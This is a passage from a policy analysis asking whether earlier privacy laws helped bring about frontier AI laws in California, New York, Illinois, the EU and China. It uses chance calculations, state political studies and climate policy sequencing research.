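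The count also depends on whether Connecticut is included and which date is used. Connecticut's 2026 law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. If it counts, two of the four frontier states have a privacy law, close to the 1.9 expected by chance. Four of the 24 states with privacy laws passed them after California and New York had signed their frontier laws. Using the 20 privacy laws that existed when those two states signed, and all 24 for Illinois, there is a 61% chance that at most one of the three frontier states other than Connecticut would have a privacy law.

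New York and Illinois show that a state can pass a frontier AI law without first passing a privacy law. The count supports neither side on the weaker claim that a privacy law makes a frontier law more likely.

### Months since ChatGPT

The supporter compares how long each place took to get its first binding rules on general-purpose or frontier models. The table gives that time to the nearest month, starting from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. California's figures are for SB 53.

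| Place | Comprehensive privacy law | Months until the rules became law | Months until they began to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Since 2021 | 7 | 9 |
| EU | Since 1995 | 18 | 32 |
| California | Since 2018 | 34 | 37 |
| New York | None | 37 | 49 |
| Illinois | None | 43 | 49 |

The three places with privacy laws came first on both measures. If the order were random, that would happen one time in ten, so the pattern is mildly suggestive. But the table includes only places that passed a frontier law. Canada has one of the older privacy laws and has gone 48 months without a frontier law, so adding it would put a place with a privacy law last. Adding most of the American states with privacy laws would do the same.

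The ranking also changes with the starting point. The EU proposed its AI bill 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so counting from the release, though natural, leaves out part of the EU's process. From the first published draft or bill to final adoption, China took about three months, New York nine, California just under 20 and the EU 38. New York, which had no privacy law, ranks second on this measure, though it had California's vetoed bill to learn from.

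California's lead over New York is especially small. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes the two states as rivals in a close race, and California's law was signed less than three months before New York's. New York's legislature had voted first, but Hochul's negotiations over amendments, which had no evident connection with privacy law, delayed the signing.

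China's AI rules came before the EU's, even though the EU had regulated personal data for 26 years before China's privacy law took effect. If more experience with data law sped up AI law, the EU's AI rules would presumably have come first.

### Early regulators and copied laws

Some governments, like California's, regulate early in many fields and would pass both kinds of law even if neither affected the other. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 state AI bills from January 2023 to October 2025 and found two combinations of conditions that went with high activity: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and high income with a Democratic governor. Six states had both combinations: California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington.

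All three frontier states are among those six. Three states drawn at random from the 50 would all fall in a given group of six about once in a thousand draws. Those odds overstate the link, because the researchers looked for conditions that matched AI activity, and California and New York were among the active states. Even so, wealth, age and party seem to identify the frontier states far better than privacy law does.

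The six states are also similar enough for a rough comparison. One of the three with comprehensive privacy laws (California, Maryland and New Jersey) has passed a frontier law, compared with two of the three without such privacy laws (Illinois, New York and Washington). The sample is tiny, but there is no sign in it that privacy law made the difference.

Denford and colleagues observe that the same political and economic divide appears in digital privacy. That may have been truer when California passed the CCPA than it is now. Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma passed privacy laws in 2026, and all three are conservative states, which Denford and colleagues associate with little AI legislation. A privacy law is therefore weaker evidence than it was of a state's willingness to regulate technology, which makes a simple count even harder to interpret.

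States also copy each other's laws, so the laws are not independent draws, as the calculation with the hat treats them. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois worked from both. Because the three laws share so much text, they amount to fewer than three pieces of evidence. Privacy laws spread in a similar way. According to Constangy, states found the CCPA too demanding and modeled their laws on Virginia's and Colorado's.

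Researchers can measure how much of a bill's text is copied. ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) compares state AI bills with model bills, including one named after the software company Workday, to find reused language. The same method could show how much of a state's AI law came from its privacy law. It would probably show a lot of text from privacy law in Colorado's law on automated decisions and very little in SB 53.

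The rules in the table also differ in strength, and China's agencies faced no opposition that could block them, so the month counts reflect more than willingness to regulate frontier AI.

### What climate research says about order

Researchers have studied the order of laws most closely in climate policy. Many economists think a price on carbon emissions is the cheapest way to reduce them, but companies and households resist paying it. Governments have often started with subsidies for clean energy instead. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner argue that this order helped California and the EU, because the early policies made clean technology cheaper and created businesses that wanted further action. They also warn that such policies can be wasteful and hard to undo.

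The theory draws on path dependence, the idea that an early choice makes some later choices easier and others harder. *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) cites the political scientist Paul Pierson's warning that a society can lock in an outcome worse than an alternative it passed over.

Pahle and colleagues also argue that anyone claiming one policy helped bring about a stricter one must show that there was a barrier to the stricter policy, that the earlier policy helped remove it in a way that can be explained, and that the stricter policy followed as a result. Otherwise, the stricter policy may have come later without the earlier one contributing to it.

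China comes closest to meeting this test because its data laws gave agencies the legal authority they needed, though privacy law supplied only part of that authority. California does not meet it, because the barrier there was Newsom's 2024 veto, which came six years after the CCPA passed. The changes over the following year were an expert report and a milder bill. In Europe, the GDPR may have overcome some reluctance to propose an AI law, but that reluctance is hard to document.

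The best statistical evidence for sequencing is encouraging but limited. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff studied large economies, including 15 that had adopted a carbon price by the end of 2020, in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022). They sorted climate policies into eight types and found that carbon pricing tended to come last in 12 of the 15. They also scored each country from 0 to 48, with one point for each type of policy it had used in each of six sectors. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year scored about 11 points higher than countries without one.

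Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that the earlier policies necessarily caused the carbon price. The link weakened when they accounted for other differences between countries, such as income. Causation could also run the other way, because a government that already plans a carbon price may pass subsidies first to lessen its impact.

They also found that countries adopting a carbon price more recently had fewer earlier policies in place, perhaps because they could learn from others. Pioneers may need preparatory steps that followers can skip, so the success of New York and Illinois without a privacy law does not prove that California gained nothing from its own. Evidence that SB 53 took little from the CCPA has to come from California itself.

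### When an early law helps a later one

The climate examples suggest four ways an early law can help. Data law offers frontier AI oversight only a little of this help.

| What the early law does | Example from climate policy | Data law and frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Makes later duties cheaper to meet | Support for solar power helped bring down its cost | Some help with securing model weights, little with safety tests |
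| Creates groups that want the later law | Renewable energy companies defended California's climate law in 2010 | A privacy profession with an interest in AI rules, mostly on personal data |
| Trains a regulator for the later task | California's air quality agency took on climate policy | Some help from existing enforcers, but new offices for frontier AI |
| Gets around an obstacle until support grows | Germany moved renewable energy to a friendlier ministry | No help in Congress, where preemption holds up both kinds of bill |

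The lack of a strong constituency is probably the most important difference. A solar company sells more panels if the government taxes coal. A privacy consultant may gain clients from a law on hiring software, but gains little from a requirement to test whether a model can help make a nerve agent. Businesses that test and audit models have the most to gain from strict frontier oversight, but only an audit requirement creates demand for their services.

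On this reasoning, a mild frontier law is a better first step towards a strict one than a privacy law is. Pahle and colleagues use "ratcheting up" for making a policy stricter over time and "ratcheting out" for extending it to new subjects or places. Moving from privacy to frontier AI would be a long ratchet out, whereas moving from published safety frameworks to independent audits would be a short ratchet up. Illinois has already taken the step to audits, building on California's law.

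The last row of the table raises a problem for the privacy-first claim in Congress. Starting with a lesser policy makes sense when legislators can pass it but cannot yet pass the better one. A federal privacy law has not met that condition since 2022.

### When an early law gets in the way

An early policy can also create opponents of later ones. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewable energy industry, which grew with the help of subsidies, resists replacing them with a stricter carbon price. Privacy groups have no comparable reason to oppose frontier AI laws, and some supported SB 53. The more relevant opponents are people who treat the early law as sufficient, as Virginia's governor did when he vetoed an AI bill.

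Lock-in is a more serious danger at the federal level. Pahle and colleagues give the example of emissions rules that exempt older polluters, since such exemptions are hard to remove later. A broad preemption clause could also be hard to remove. If Congress passed a weak privacy law that displaced state rules on AI, companies would have a strong interest in keeping the clause, and advocates would need a new federal statute to repeal it.

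Taking an easy step first also may not make the hard step easier. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a model of the US economy to compare climate strategies that begin with subsidies to those that begin with penalties. The strategies that began with subsidies still needed penalties of similar size later to reach the same long-term emissions cuts. Frontier AI looks similar, because a legislature that has passed a privacy law still has to write nearly every duty on frontier developers.

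Finally, passing a privacy law first may use up time and political will needed for AI oversight. There is some evidence of crowding out, but in the other direction, with AI displacing privacy law. Bloomberg Law's *As States Fail to Pass Consumer Privacy Laws, AI Rules* (2025) reports that no state had passed a new comprehensive privacy law that year and describes AI as probably a large part of the reason. But four states passed privacy laws in 2026 while state legislatures were still busy with AI, so the two subjects do not seem to crowd each other out very much.

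### Studies of privacy law and later AI law

No published study appears to test directly whether a privacy law makes a later AI law more likely. Even in climate policy, where the theory is older, only a few studies have tested sequencing with numbers, according to Chaianong, Lilliestam and Milioritsas, in *Which drives what?*

The study closest in design is *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024). They followed every state year by year until it passed its first AI law, and looked for conditions that made passage more likely. Their data cover 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States were less likely to pass one when unemployment or inflation was high. They were somewhat more likely to do so under full Democratic control, though that result was only weakly significant. A neighbouring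 state's AI law made no significant difference.

Neither Parinandi and colleagues nor Denford and colleagues included privacy law among the possible causes. Adding it to the earlier study would not have helped much, because that study's data end in August 2022, when only five states had a comprehensive privacy law and ChatGPT did not exist.

Researchers could now do a better study, at least of AI law in general. They could compare states where a privacy bill narrowly passed with similar states where one narrowly failed, and see which later passed more AI laws. New York, whose privacy bill passed only one chamber, would be useful in the second group. The comparison would work best for automated-decision laws, which are more numerous than frontier AI laws and closer to privacy law.

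Researchers will need more frontier AI laws to count. If ten states had such laws and at least eight of them were among today's 24 privacy-law states, an overlap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. That pattern would be worth explaining, but researchers would still have to rule out the possibilities that states copied each other or that the same states tend to favor regulation in general.
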